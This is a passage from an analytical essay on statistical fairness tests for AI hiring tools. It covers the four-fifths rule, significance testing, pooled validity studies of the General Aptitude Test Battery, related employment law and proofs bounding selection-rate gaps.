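The first fault is that the ratio does not account for the number of applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10 of each. Both select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The smaller firm therefore selects three men and two women. If it had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group.

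A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups really had the same prospects. A common version, the z-test, divides the gap between the two selection rates by the typical size of chance fluctuations:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

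For the larger firm, z = 0.10 ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.02), or about 1.6. Its gap is stronger evidence of a real difference than the smaller firm's, but it still isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the ratio is 0.67, as it is for both firms, but z is about 5.2, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

The rule does even worse on false alarms. Suppose an employer selects applicants by a lottery that gives each a one-in-four chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 0.4% of rounds. With 100 of each, this happens in about 36% of rounds, and with 10 of each, in more than 75%. In 2006, Roth, Bobko and Switzer simulated hiring rounds and also found that the rule often produces false alarms, which is a reason for caution about using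 it alone.

Comparing more groups makes chance violations more likely. With five groups of 100 applicants in the same lottery, at least one group falls below four-fifths of the highest rate in nearly nine out of ten rounds. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, which is nearly true even of a lottery when the four-fifths comparison is used alone.

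Significance tests remove most of these false alarms, but they often miss real gaps when the numbers are small. If an employer's true selection rates are 30% and 20%, and 100 people of each sex apply, the gap will be statistically significant only about 37% of the time. When the numbers are very large, even gaps that hardly matter can be significant. An employer that selects 50% of 20,000 men and 49% of 20,000 women has a ratio of 0.98 but fails the significance test, with a z of 2.0. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva made this point about federal enforcement in a 2013 article subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad", which Raghavan and Kim cite.

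Reasonable tests can also give different results on the same data. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the chi-squared test (equivalent to the z-test here) gives a p-value just under 5%, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly instead of approximating them, gives about 7%, so the gap is not significant. Watkins and Chen note that judges in such cases have to decide on the facts.

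An employer's sample size depends mostly on how many people apply, but a provider testing a model on invented résumés can choose its sample size. It can generate 20,000 pairs and make a trivial gap significant, or stop at 100 and report that it found no significant difference. Knowing whether the gap is significant is therefore of little use in judging a model unless the provider also gives the size of the gap and its margin of error. In the example of 30% against 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.41 to 1.09 with 100 applicants of each sex, and from 0.57 to 0.78 with 1,000. The first result is compatible with a severe disparity or none, while the second is fairly clear evidence of a ratio below 0.8.

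### Selective jobs and moving cutoffs

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim contrast an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though its hiring rates differ by 17 percentage points, compared with half a point for the first.

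Counting rejections also changes the comparison. The selective employer rejects 98% of white applicants and 98.5% of Black applicants, which is nearly the same. The other employer rejects 10% and 27%, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. The four-fifths rule flags only the selective employer, but at most sample sizes a significance test would flag only the other. With 100 applicants in each group, the 17-point gap is significant (z = 3.1), while the half-point gap would need about 5,300 in each group. Raghavan and Kim think it far from obvious that the more selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, and it would be hard to say without knowing more about the jobs.

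The insurer's written test has already shown that moving a pass mark changes the ratio. The effect is large even when the groups' scores differ only modestly. Consider two bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group would have the better score about 58% of the time. Yet the impact ratio can be almost anything from severe to negligible:

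| Share of higher-scoring group that passes | Share of lower-scoring group that passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 60% | 48.1% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 |

Every row uses the same scores, so a model's scores have no impact ratio until someone sets a cutoff. A provider that reports a ratio of 0.93 for its model has assumed a cutoff, even if it doesn't state one. Publishing the ratio at every possible cutoff would be more honest, but the results would still describe only the applicants the provider tested.

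An employer can also exploit the cutoff. It might set a pass mark so low that 90% of the higher-scoring group pass and the ratio is 0.93, well above 0.8. It could then call applicants in order of score until it has filled its vacancies. The screening stage passes the four-fifths rule, but hiring by rank still harms the lower-scoring group. Raghavan and Kim warn that a legal regime focused on selection rates could encourage this. They also note that a single threshold does not describe employers who work down a ranked list, or managers who weigh the score with other factors.

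Sometimes it isn't clear who the applicants are. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a recruitment platform and recommends the ten best people for a post, none of whom has applied. If it recommends seven men and three women from a platform with equal numbers of each, the ratio is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. If the comparison covers only people in the relevant industry, and 70% of those are men, the ratio is 1. Both pools are defensible, so a firm that wants to pass can choose the second.

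### How the rule became a software metric

Computer scientists took up the rule in the mid-2010s, when they were looking for a definition of fairness that a program could check. The influential version is by Feldman and colleagues (2015), whose definition Watkins and Chen reproduce. A set of decisions has "disparate impact" if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group, and X = 0 marks everyone else. In words, the minority's rate of favorable decisions is no more than 80% of the majority's.

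This looks like the agencies' rule in mathematical notation. In an early version of the same paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) compared the two line by line and found several changes of meaning:

- The agencies would generally regard a low ratio as evidence. In the new version it *is* disparate impact.
- The agencies were writing about certain employment decisions. The definition covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome, such as a loan or bail.
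- The agencies compared each racial or ethnic group separately. The definition has only two groups.
- The agencies compared each group with whichever group did best. The definition compares the minority with the majority.

The last two changes can hide a large disparity. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants, 70% of Asian applicants and 40% of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. The two-group definition combines Asian and Black applicants, whose overall rate is 55%, so the ratio is 55 ÷ 60, or 0.92, which passes. Watkins and Chen show that a better formula is easy to write. It divides each group's rate by the highest rate and reports the lowest result. They don't think this solves the main problem, which is that a single ratio is now called by the name of a whole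 area of law.

Bias-testing software then spread the ratio. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven toolkits, and six had a suggested threshold of 80%. The four free toolkits had more than 600,000 downloads by February 2022, though automated systems download software repeatedly, so the number of users was smaller. The documentation for Audit-AI, a free toolkit from the hiring-test company pymetrics, described a ratio of 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to measures the agencies never had in mind, such as the rate at which a model wrongly flags people, and marked models within that range as passing its audit.

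The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and did not call its ratio "disparate impact". This had limited effect. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit.

Watkins and colleagues call this "epistemic trespassing", a philosopher's term for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. Software that calculates the ratio does not determine which people to compare or whether the practice caused the gap, and it omits the later steps of a disparate impact case. A developer who reads "disparate impact: none" in its output may still think the model is legally safe.

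Their objection to the name and the threshold is right, but the 2022 version goes too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. Courts have sometimes accepted a low ratio as enough for the first step, and some use the ratio to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. The 2024 version is a little more careful, calling the ratio irrelevant "in the large".

### Judging past decisions and shaping future ones

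Courts use selection rates to assess how an employer's practice affected real people, while developers can use the same figures to build a model. Raghavan and Kim think much of the trouble comes from confusing these two uses. They use the term *statistical parity test* for any test that compares groups' selection rates without considering whether the decisions were correct, including the four-fifths rule, the z-test and Fisher's exact test.

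Machine learning normally means searching for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on a set of data. A developer can build the four-fifths rule into that search by allowing only models whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. Commercial vendors of hiring tools more often apply the rule by hand. They build a model, run parity tests, remove the data that contribute most to any gap, and rebuild the model until it passes.

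Industrial psychologists have long checked impact ratios before an employer uses a test. They weigh the ratio against validity and other considerations, then decide whether to change the test. An automated search for models that pass the four-fifths rule instead fixes this trade-off in advance, and the developer may never see the rejected models or learn why the groups scored differently. Raghavan and Kim worry that developers will build models to pass the test instead of finding the source of the unfairness. Vendors have a financial reason to build such models, because plaintiffs have a harder time challenging a model that passes.

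A parity test is also a poor target because a useless model can meet it. A model that scores applicants at random will pass, apart from occasional failures by chance. Another model might rank men accurately and women almost at random, yet select the same share of each. It would pass, but good female applicants would lose out to weaker ones, and the employer would learn to distrust the women it hired.

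The developer can also choose the test data. Suppose a model with a fixed cutoff selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. If the developer adds 25 women with unusually strong résumés, and the model selects 15 of them, the women's rate rises to 35 out of 125, or 28%. The ratio goes from 0.67 to 0.93 without any change to the model. A developer can make a statistically significant result less likely by testing fewer people. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta.

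Raghavan and Kim considered whether a regulator could prevent this by keeping a standard set of test applicants. They saw a practical obstacle because hiring tools need different inputs, such as interview videos or answers to a tool's own questions. Nearly all general-purpose models can read the same résumé, so a shared test set is more feasible for them than for the tools Raghavan and Kim had in mind. A regulator would still have to choose the jobs, the instructions and the cutoff.

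Raghavan and Kim add that parity tests do not suit software that extracts skills from résumés or writes free text about candidates, since its output has no selection rate. To test the insurer's interview summaries, someone would first have to turn them into decisions, perhaps by asking managers to read them and choose whom to hire, and the resulting ratio would then partly reflect the managers' own judgment.

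A developer who tests a hiring tool in advance can still check whether its predictions are equally accurate for each group. For example, if the tool predicts how long clerks will stay, the developer can compare its predictions with records of how long past clerks stayed. Raghavan and Kim base their proposal for audits on this kind of check. An employer looking back cannot make this check for the people it rejected, because it never learns how they would have performed. The provider of a general-purpose model usually has no records of how workers performed, so it has the drawbacks of testing in advance without this benefit.

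### What parity tests can still catch

Raghavan and Kim would still keep parity tests, because outcome records may be biased. Suppose an insurer has 100 male and 100 female clerks, and 60 of each do good work. Their supervisors underrate women and rate 60 of the men but only 45 of the women as good. A model that learned to reproduce those ratings perfectly would pick 60 men and 45 women. Accuracy checks would show no errors for either sex, because they compare the model's picks with the supervisors' ratings. The impact ratio, however, would be 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

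A parity test detects the problem because it does not use the ratings. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish this case from one in which the women really did worse work. It can only give the insurer a reason to investigate, which is roughly what the agencies wanted from the four-fifths rule. Bad ratings are a real possibility, as in *Albemarle*, where supervisors compared employees without any clear standard.

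Parity tests can also prompt a firm to look for less discriminatory models. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that several models can be about equally accurate on the same task but differ widely in their selection rates for different groups. A firm that never compares selection rates has no reason to look for the model with the smallest gap. A deployer of a general-purpose model, such as an insurer hiring clerks, can do a simple version of this search by trying two sets of instructions on the same past applicants with the same cutoff. If both predict clerks' error rates equally well, but one has a selection-rate ratio of 0.7 and the other 0.9, the second is probably a less discriminatory alternative, whether or not 0.8 is the right threshold.

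Raghavan and Kim oppose letting a passing result protect a firm from later claims. Such protection would give firms even more reason to choose convenient test data, and a model that passed on data reflecting the developer's guess about who would apply could go on rejecting real applicants without anyone checking.

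## Using one test for many jobs: pooled validity studies and the General Aptitude Test Battery

In the 1980s the US Employment Service began using one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, to refer applicants to thousands of kinds of jobs. Researchers had studied only about 500 jobs, and the Service relied on their pooled results for the rest. This is the closest precedent in employment testing for a general-purpose model, because the test had such varied uses and most had not been studied individually. The record is also unusually good, because a committee of the National Academy of Sciences later reanalyzed the data.

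### Why studies of the same test disagree

For much of the twentieth century, industrial psychologists believed that a test's validity was specific to each workplace. When employers studied the same test for what looked like the same job, they got very different correlations between scores and performance. Psychologists thought that the jobs differed in ways a job analysis had missed, and that an employer could therefore trust only a study of its own staff. The strict rule in *Albemarle* on jobs that nobody has studied dates from this period.

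From 1977 onward, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of the disagreement between validity studies came from sampling error, the chance variation in results from small samples. They concluded that a test's validity often holds across many jobs and settings, a claim known as *validity generalization*.

Suppose four insurers each give the same test to 100 clerks and correlate the scores with supervisors' ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) They get 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, so the test seems to work at two companies and fail at the other two. Schmidt and Hunter would instead pool the four results:

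1. Average the correlations, giving larger studies more weight. The four studies are the same size, so the average is 0.20.
2. Calculate how much the results would vary by chance if the true correlation were 0.20 everywhere. With r as the average correlation and n as the number of people per study, the expected variance is (1 − r²)² ÷ (n − 1), or 0.96² ÷ 99 ≈ 0.0093.
3. Subtract this from the variance of the actual results, which is 0.0125. The remainder is 0.0032, a standard deviation of about 0.06.

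Chance would therefore account for about three-quarters of the variation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 90% of them are above 0.20 − 1.28 × 0.06, or 0.13, so the test probably has some validity at nearly all such companies. (With only four studies, the remainder is a rough estimate.)

Two further corrections raise the average correlation. The first is for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same clerk differently, and this noise weakens the correlation, so analysts divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The second is for *range restriction*. A study of current employees leaves out the people the employer turned away, and if most low scorers are missing, the test looks less useful than it would be among all applicants.

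Both corrections depend on figures that researchers often have to assume. If the ratings' reliability is 0.80 and there is no range restriction, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.22. If the reliability is 0.60 and the employees' scores are only 80% as spread out as the applicants', the same correlation becomes 0.32.

Real data support Schmidt and Hunter on sampling error. The National Academies' *GATB Validities*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, covers 755 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery. The correlations for the battery's cognitive score ranged from about −0.2 to above 0.7, and only about half were between 0.11 and 0.30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, 85% were in that range.

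### From 500 jobs to 12,000

The battery in those studies was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which state job centers had used since 1947. *Pegues v. Miss. State Employment Service* (N.D. Miss. 1980) describes it as eight written tests and four that used apparatus, which together measured nine aptitudes, from vocabulary and arithmetic to finger dexterity. At that time, centers selected applicants using shorter combinations of these tests, with each combination validated for a specific occupation.

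Hunter then pooled 515 of the studies for the Employment Service. He sorted jobs into five broad families and estimated how well cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor scores predicted performance in each. The Service used this evidence to promote a new referral system that could cover all of the roughly 12,000 jobs in the US economy. Every applicant who took the battery got five scores, one for each job family, and the center referred the highest scorers first. According to the National Academies, most of the participating offices added the system to their existing procedures instead of replacing them.

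Black and Hispanic applicants scored between half and one standard deviation lower on average than the majority group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that half the majority group passes would pass 31% of the lower-scoring group when the gap is half a standard deviation, and 16% when it is a full one. The impact ratios would be 0.62 and 0.32.

To avoid this, the Employment Service ranked each applicant only against others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). In an example from the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 in the same job family would both receive a 70 and the same referral priority. Employers saw the 70 but not the applicant's group. William Bradford Reynolds, then head of the Justice Department's civil rights division,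 regarded the practice as intentional racial discrimination. The dispute led the Labor Department to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which resulted in the report *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor.

### The committee's validity figures

The committee had 264 newer studies, mostly from after 1972, that Hunter had not used. In these studies, the average correlation fell from 0.25 for all three scores to 0.21 for the cognitive score, 0.17 for the perceptual score, and 0.13 for the psychomotor score.

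The National Academies committee found no convincing explanation for the drop. It appeared even within the same job families and with the same kind of performance measure. The newer studies included more Black workers, for whom the battery predicted less well, but this could explain little of the drop. Range restriction was slightly milder in the newer studies, which should have raised the correlations. Calculating the correlations separately for each employer made almost no difference, which counts against the suspicion that pooling workers from different employers had added noise to the ratings. The committee called the drop "a mystery" and advised against assuming that old results would hold for future jobs.

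The committee also rejected much of Hunter's correction. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings and treated the entire US workforce as the applicant pool for every job. The committee thought the second assumption unrealistic, since highly educated people rarely apply for minimum-wage jobs. It assumed a reliability of 0.80 and made no correction for range restriction, because nobody had data on the actual applicants. Hunter's overall validity estimate for the cognitive score was 0.47, while the committee got 0.22 from the newer studies with its own corrections.

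Across all 755 studies, the committee estimated an average validity of about 0.30, with validities between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90% of jobs. A validity of 0.30 is useful but modest. In a scoring example from the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, a white applicant who scores higher than 84% of the norm group has a 60% chance of being a better-than-average worker, compared with 40% for one who scores higher than only 16%.

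The committee nevertheless accepted the principle of validity generalization. It thought the range it had found would roughly hold for the kinds of jobs the Employment Service usually handled, but it could not say how well the 500 jobs represented the other 11,500.

### Prediction by group

The pooled average hid a difference between groups. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* analyzes 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.12 for the 6,290 Black workers and 0.19 for the 11,923 nonminority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or lower, so their scores were almost no use to employers for predicting performance.

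This *differential validity* does not show that the battery underrated Black workers. To test that, the committee compared two equations for predicting performance from test scores, one fitted to all workers and one fitted to Black workers alone. The common equation usually gave Black workers similar or slightly higher predictions. At the average Black score, it overpredicted performance by a median of 0.13 standard deviations.

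Most of the performance data were supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. The committee cites Kraiger and Ford's review of 74 studies, in which white and Black supervisors each tended to give higher ratings to workers of their own race. A second review by Ford and colleagues found racial gaps of about the same size in ratings and in objective measures such as output and absences, which suggests that rater bias did not fully explain the gaps in ratings. The committee still treated possible bias as a reason for caution. Pooling studies does not remove a bias that supervisors in most of them share.

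The committee also pointed out that accurate prediction is only one idea of fairness. It used a study of 136 carpenters and set arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for good work:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good work | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor work | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, good work | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor work | 11 | 24 |

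Among those who passed, 13% of white and 38% of Black carpenters did poor work, so a pass overstated how well Black carpenters would do. But among the good workers, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed the test. The National Academies committee explained that when a test predicts imperfectly, good workers from any group with lower average scores are more likely to fail, even if the test's predictions are unbiased. The committee thought it unfair for most of the burden of the test's errors to fall on groups that had already suffered discrimination.

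### The end of the referral system

For this reason the committee recommended that the Employment Service go on adjusting scores for Black and Hispanic applicants. It wanted employers to see two numbers: the applicant's rank within their own group, and the chance that the applicant would be a better-than-average worker. The National Academies committee also recommended that:

- every center using the system keep another route to referral, since otherwise some people might score low everywhere and never get referred to a job;
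- the Employment Service tone down its claims for the battery and stop putting dollar figures on the benefits;
- the Service replace old versions of the test regularly, for security, and make it less dependent on speed;
- officials tell employers plainly that they remained legally responsible for their hiring. Several employers had told the committee that they thought a government test protected them from lawsuits.

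In July 1990 the Labor Department proposed suspending the use of the battery for referrals while it did more research. Congress then banned the score conversion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, with support from both parties. The Act prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring applicants. The Employment Service could no longer use the conversion, which had made large-scale use of the battery tolerable. Without it, the scores would have had severe adverse impact.

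If a model rates Black applicants lower on average, the ban probably also prohibits the deployer from adding points to their ratings or giving them a lower cutoff, even if a statistician could show that the deployer would then reject fewer good workers. The deployer would have to change what the model assesses or how it assesses it.

### Later doubts about the corrections

Hunter's larger corrections remained influential long after the referral system ended. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter summarized validity research and reported a corrected validity of 0.51 for general cognitive ability, which made it the central predictor in their account of hiring. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had systematically overcorrected for range restriction.

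Most pooled studies did not report how restricted their scores were, so researchers took a typical figure from those that did and applied it to all. But many studies were concurrent, meaning the employer tested people it had already hired by some other method. Unless that method correlated strongly with the test, few low scorers would be missing, and the standard correction would be too large. Sackett and colleagues estimated validity at 0.31 for cognitive ability and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions. Sackett called the work a "course correction" for the field, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the profession's main American society.

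*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the case against correcting concurrent studies. Other critics say the new estimates rest on too many subjective decisions and ignore job complexity, although cognitive tests tend to predict better in complex jobs. Critics also note that the new figures result mostly from leaving out the correction, on the premise that most of the pooled studies were concurrent.

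The critics are right that many of these studies probably have some range restriction, and assuming there is none is also an assumption. But a correction that nobody can check is a poor basis for telling employers that a test works, and the Academy's committee concluded much the same in 1989. The dispute is over people who do not appear in the data, and decades of studies have not settled it.

### Borrowing evidence under the Uniform Guidelines

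The agencies wrote the Uniform Guidelines before validity generalization had much influence, and they set stricter conditions for an employer that wants to use someone else's study. Psychologists call this *transported validity*. Section 7, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), has three requirements for criterion-related evidence:

- The original studies must clearly show that the procedure is valid.
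- People in both jobs must perform "substantially the same major work behaviors", and the employer needs job analyses of both jobs to show this.
- The studies must include a fairness study for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the borrower's labor market.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of other validity studies*, employers that buy a test should also make sure that the publisher has evidence of its validity and will provide it if needed. Even then, an employer may not rely on outside studies if they involve other variables likely to affect validity significantly. For an AI model, the instructions it is given are likely to be such a variable.

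Section 8 encourages employers to run studies together. If a joint study meets the technical standards, each participant can use it without a separate study, again unless something about its own situation is likely to change the result. Section 9, the Code of Federal Regulations' *No assumption of validity* (1978), rules out using a test's general reputation, its name, casual reports that it works or any promotional literature in place of evidence of validity, so a vendor's description of a product as "bias-free" would not count.

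*Synthetic validity* is a way to build evidence that a test predicts performance in a job nobody has studied as a whole. Researchers break jobs into components that recur, such as entering figures, checking documents against rules or calming angry customers, and find out which tests predict performance on each. An employer with a new job then breaks it into such components and combines the existing evidence for them. The insurer might use data from bank tellers on entering figures and data from tax offices on checking documents.

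The method dates from the 1950s and needs much more detailed data than an ordinary pooled study, because supervisors must rate workers separately on each component. Supervisors often give a worker similar ratings on everything, so researchers have trouble telling the components apart. The Guidelines could permit such methods, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for validity studies* (2000) does not preclude other professionally acceptable techniques.

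### Two court cases

Hunter testified in both of the best-known cases on validity generalization. In *Pegues*, Black and female applicants sued over a job center in Cleveland, Mississippi, that used parts of the GATB to select table workers, practical nurses and nurse aides. The trial judge accepted almost all of Hunter's evidence, finding that differences in location, job duties or applicants did not perceptibly change a test's validity, and that even "gross changes in job duties" did not destroy it.

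*Pegues v. Mississippi State Employment Service* gives validity generalization less support than this suggests. In 1983, the Fifth Circuit upheld the ruling on the tests because the plaintiffs had not proved adverse impact. The court therefore had no reason to consider validity, and it said in a footnote that it was not addressing the challenge to the expert testimony.

The Sixth Circuit rejected Hunter's evidence in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Atlas Paper Box Company* (1989). Atlas, a box manufacturer in Chattanooga, Tennessee, gave office applicants the Wonderlic, the short intelligence test from *Griggs*. It set a cutoff of 25, although the publisher suggested 21 for typists, 19 for file clerks and 18 for telephone operators. Over fifteen years it hired no Black office workers and 121 white ones, 29 of whom had scored below 25. Hunter defended the test with studies of clerical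 work elsewhere, but he had never visited the office or studied its jobs.

The majority held that validity generalization was "not appropriate" in these circumstances, because someone had to investigate the jobs on site and show that they were similar to the ones in the studies. It did not decide whether a company with better evidence could justify using the Wonderlic to test clerks. Judge Cook, writing separately, went further and called Hunter's theory "totally unacceptable" as a matter of law. He recalled an earlier case in which Hunter had testified to a high correlation between cognitive ability and being a good lemon picker. The other two judges did not adopt Cook's view, though later readers sometimes attribute it to the court.

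Atlas employed only 25 to 30 clerks. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, which is higher than the GATB's validity for most jobs, so a study of Atlas's own staff would probably have found no significant correlation even if the test worked. The majority's answer was reasonable, since a small employer can compare its jobs with those in a larger study much more easily than it can run a useful study itself. Many deployers of AI models would also find it easier to compare their uses with those in a larger study than to run a useful one themselves.

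### How far the precedent applies to a model

The Employment Service had three things that the provider of a general-purpose model lacks. It used the same test in every study, apart from a few alternate versions. Nearly all of its studies measured either job performance (mostly through supervisors' ratings) or success in training. It also had hundreds of studies, covering more than 75,000 workers.

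Because each deployer writes its own instructions for a model, each in effect gives a somewhat different test. Providers also replace their models often, sometimes within months, so a study that follows new clerks for a year may not finish before the model is replaced. The GATB's validity fell over the decades even though the test barely changed, and the committee could not explain why. The validity of a model that changes often is unlikely to be more stable.

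The shortage of outcome data is harder to fix. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review research on AI recruitment tools and organize 40 representative works. They warn that better results on a company's private records do not prove better hiring or job performance. Many tools learn from clicks, applications or recruiters' responses, which partly depend on whom the software showed. Zhao and Wei also decided against a pooled estimate because the studies differed in tasks, applicants and outcomes and had no common measure of effect, which Schmidt and Hunter's method requires.

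Even good pooled evidence would settle only part of the fairness question. The GATB had positive average validity, somewhat lower validity for Black workers, and severe adverse impact without score conversion. A provider could show that its model's ratings are valid across many jobs and still not know whether those ratings work equally well for each group at a particular employer.

Parts of the method would still be useful. A provider could have its model rate the same past applicants under fifty versions of the instructions, correlate each set of ratings with the applicants' later performance, and subtract the variation due to chance. The calculation would have to allow for the fifty correlations varying together, since they come from the same people. The remaining variation would show how much the wording matters. If it were small, the provider would have some reason to apply results from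 one set of instructions to another, at least for that job and version of the model.

Deployers could supply the missing outcomes through a joint study of the kind that section 8 encourages. Twenty insurers with 30 clerks each would have 600 clerks in total, enough to detect a correlation as low as about 0.08 if the insurers all used the same model, instructions and measure of performance. They would have to agree to keep that version of the model until the study ended. A provider that wanted evidence for other kinds of work would need a similar group of deployers for each kind, and would have to decide which uses to sample from each family of uses.

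## Mathematical results on fairness guarantees for unknown uses

Deployers will find uses for a model that its provider did not test, however carefully the provider samples them. A mathematical proof could in principle cover those uses too, because it applies to every decision that meets its conditions, including unforeseen ones. Researchers have proved some guarantees of this kind and shown that others are impossible, but both sets of results depend heavily on their conditions.

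### A limit on every later decision

Suppose a model labels each applicant strong, adequate or weak, and the insurer's manager sees only those labels. Computer scientists call a description that stands in for a person a *representation* or an encoding. It can be a label, a list of numbers or a written summary. If two groups have a similar mix of encodings, anyone who decides from the encodings alone will select the groups at similar rates.

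The proof is short. Let P(z) be the share of group A's applicants who have encoding z, Q(z) the share of group B's, and h(z) the probability that the manager selects a person with that encoding. The gap between the groups' selection rates is

Σ h(z)P(z) − Σ h(z)Q(z) = Σ h(z)[P(z) − Q(z)]

Since h(z) lies between 0 and 1, the gap in A's favor is largest when a manager selects everyone whose encoding is more common in A, and nobody else. The gap is then the sum of P(z) − Q(z) over those encodings, which is the *total variation distance* between the groups' encodings. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of encodings and 1 if they have none in common. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so the same limit applies to gaps in B's favor. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for predictions that ignore a person's group.

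The bound also covers free text, such as interview summaries, which has no selection rate of its own. If managers decide from the summaries alone, the gap in their decisions between two groups cannot exceed the distance between the groups' summaries. The bound does not account for anything else a manager learns about a candidate, such as a name or the sound of a voice.

A small distance can allow a severe disparity in selection rates. Suppose the model labels 10% of group A strong, 50% adequate and 40% weak, while the figures for group B are 5%, 50% and 45%. Only "strong" is more common in A, by five points, so the distance is 0.05. If the insurer interviews only the strong applicants, it selects 10% of A and 5% of B, an impact ratio of 0.5. A distance of 0.05 guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only when the higher of the two selection rates is at least 25%. For a job that takes 2% of applicants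 from the group with the higher rate, the distance would have to be 0.004 or less to guarantee that ratio.

Making the distance that small can also reduce accuracy. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of A and 40% of B would do the job well. Any rule that selects the same share of each group must then misjudge at least 10% of all applicants.

For a language model that reads whole résumés, the encoding is in effect the résumé. Names, colleges and clubs often reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so the distance between groups may be close to 1, and the bound then permits almost any gap. A provider that wanted a useful guarantee would have to add a step that removes most of this information before the decision.

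### A different applicant pool

The distance also depends on who applies. Suppose a model accepts only applicants who hold a bookkeeping certificate. In one city, 50% of each group holds the certificate, so the distance is 0 and the impact ratio is 1. In another city, 50% of one group and 30% of the other hold it, so the same model has a distance of 0.2 and an impact ratio of 0.6.

Raghavan and Kim conclude that a firm has to re-evaluate its model in each place where it will be used and again as conditions change. They also suggest, without proof, that perhaps no non-trivial model passes a statistical parity test in two different contexts.

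The nearest proof is by Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. They were responding to a hope that Zemel and colleagues had expressed in 2013, that a good enough encoding could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Their argument against it takes three steps:

1. Take any yes-or-no rule that does not give everybody the same answer. There must be a person in one group whom it accepts and a person in the other group whom it rejects.
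2. Imagine an applicant pool made up entirely of people like those two.
3. In that pool, the rule accepts all of one group and none of the other.

So no encoding that lets a decision-maker tell any two people apart can guarantee similar selection rates in every conceivable pool. The proof is sound, but the pool in step 2 is the most extreme possible, so the result doesn't imply that a rule that passes in New York will fail in Atlanta.

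The proof also does not support the stronger reading of Raghavan and Kim's remark. If both groups pass a typing test at equal rates in both cities, a model that selects on typing satisfies the four-fifths rule in both. Accepting every certificate holder, and each other applicant with a probability of 80%, would satisfy the rule in every possible pool, because nobody's chance would be less than four-fifths of anyone else's. This would be a poor way to choose clerks, and Lechner and colleagues' proof does not cover rules that use a lottery. The remark is better taken as a warning that a useful model may not pass in both places, and that a provider needs data from both to find out.

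A weaker guarantee carries over to a new pool. The gap there is at most the old distance plus the changes in each group's mix of encodings. In the certificate example, this limit is 0 + 0 + 0.2, which equals the actual gap. The provider could publish the old distance, but only the deployer can measure the changes, and a deployer with the data to measure them could calculate the new distance directly.

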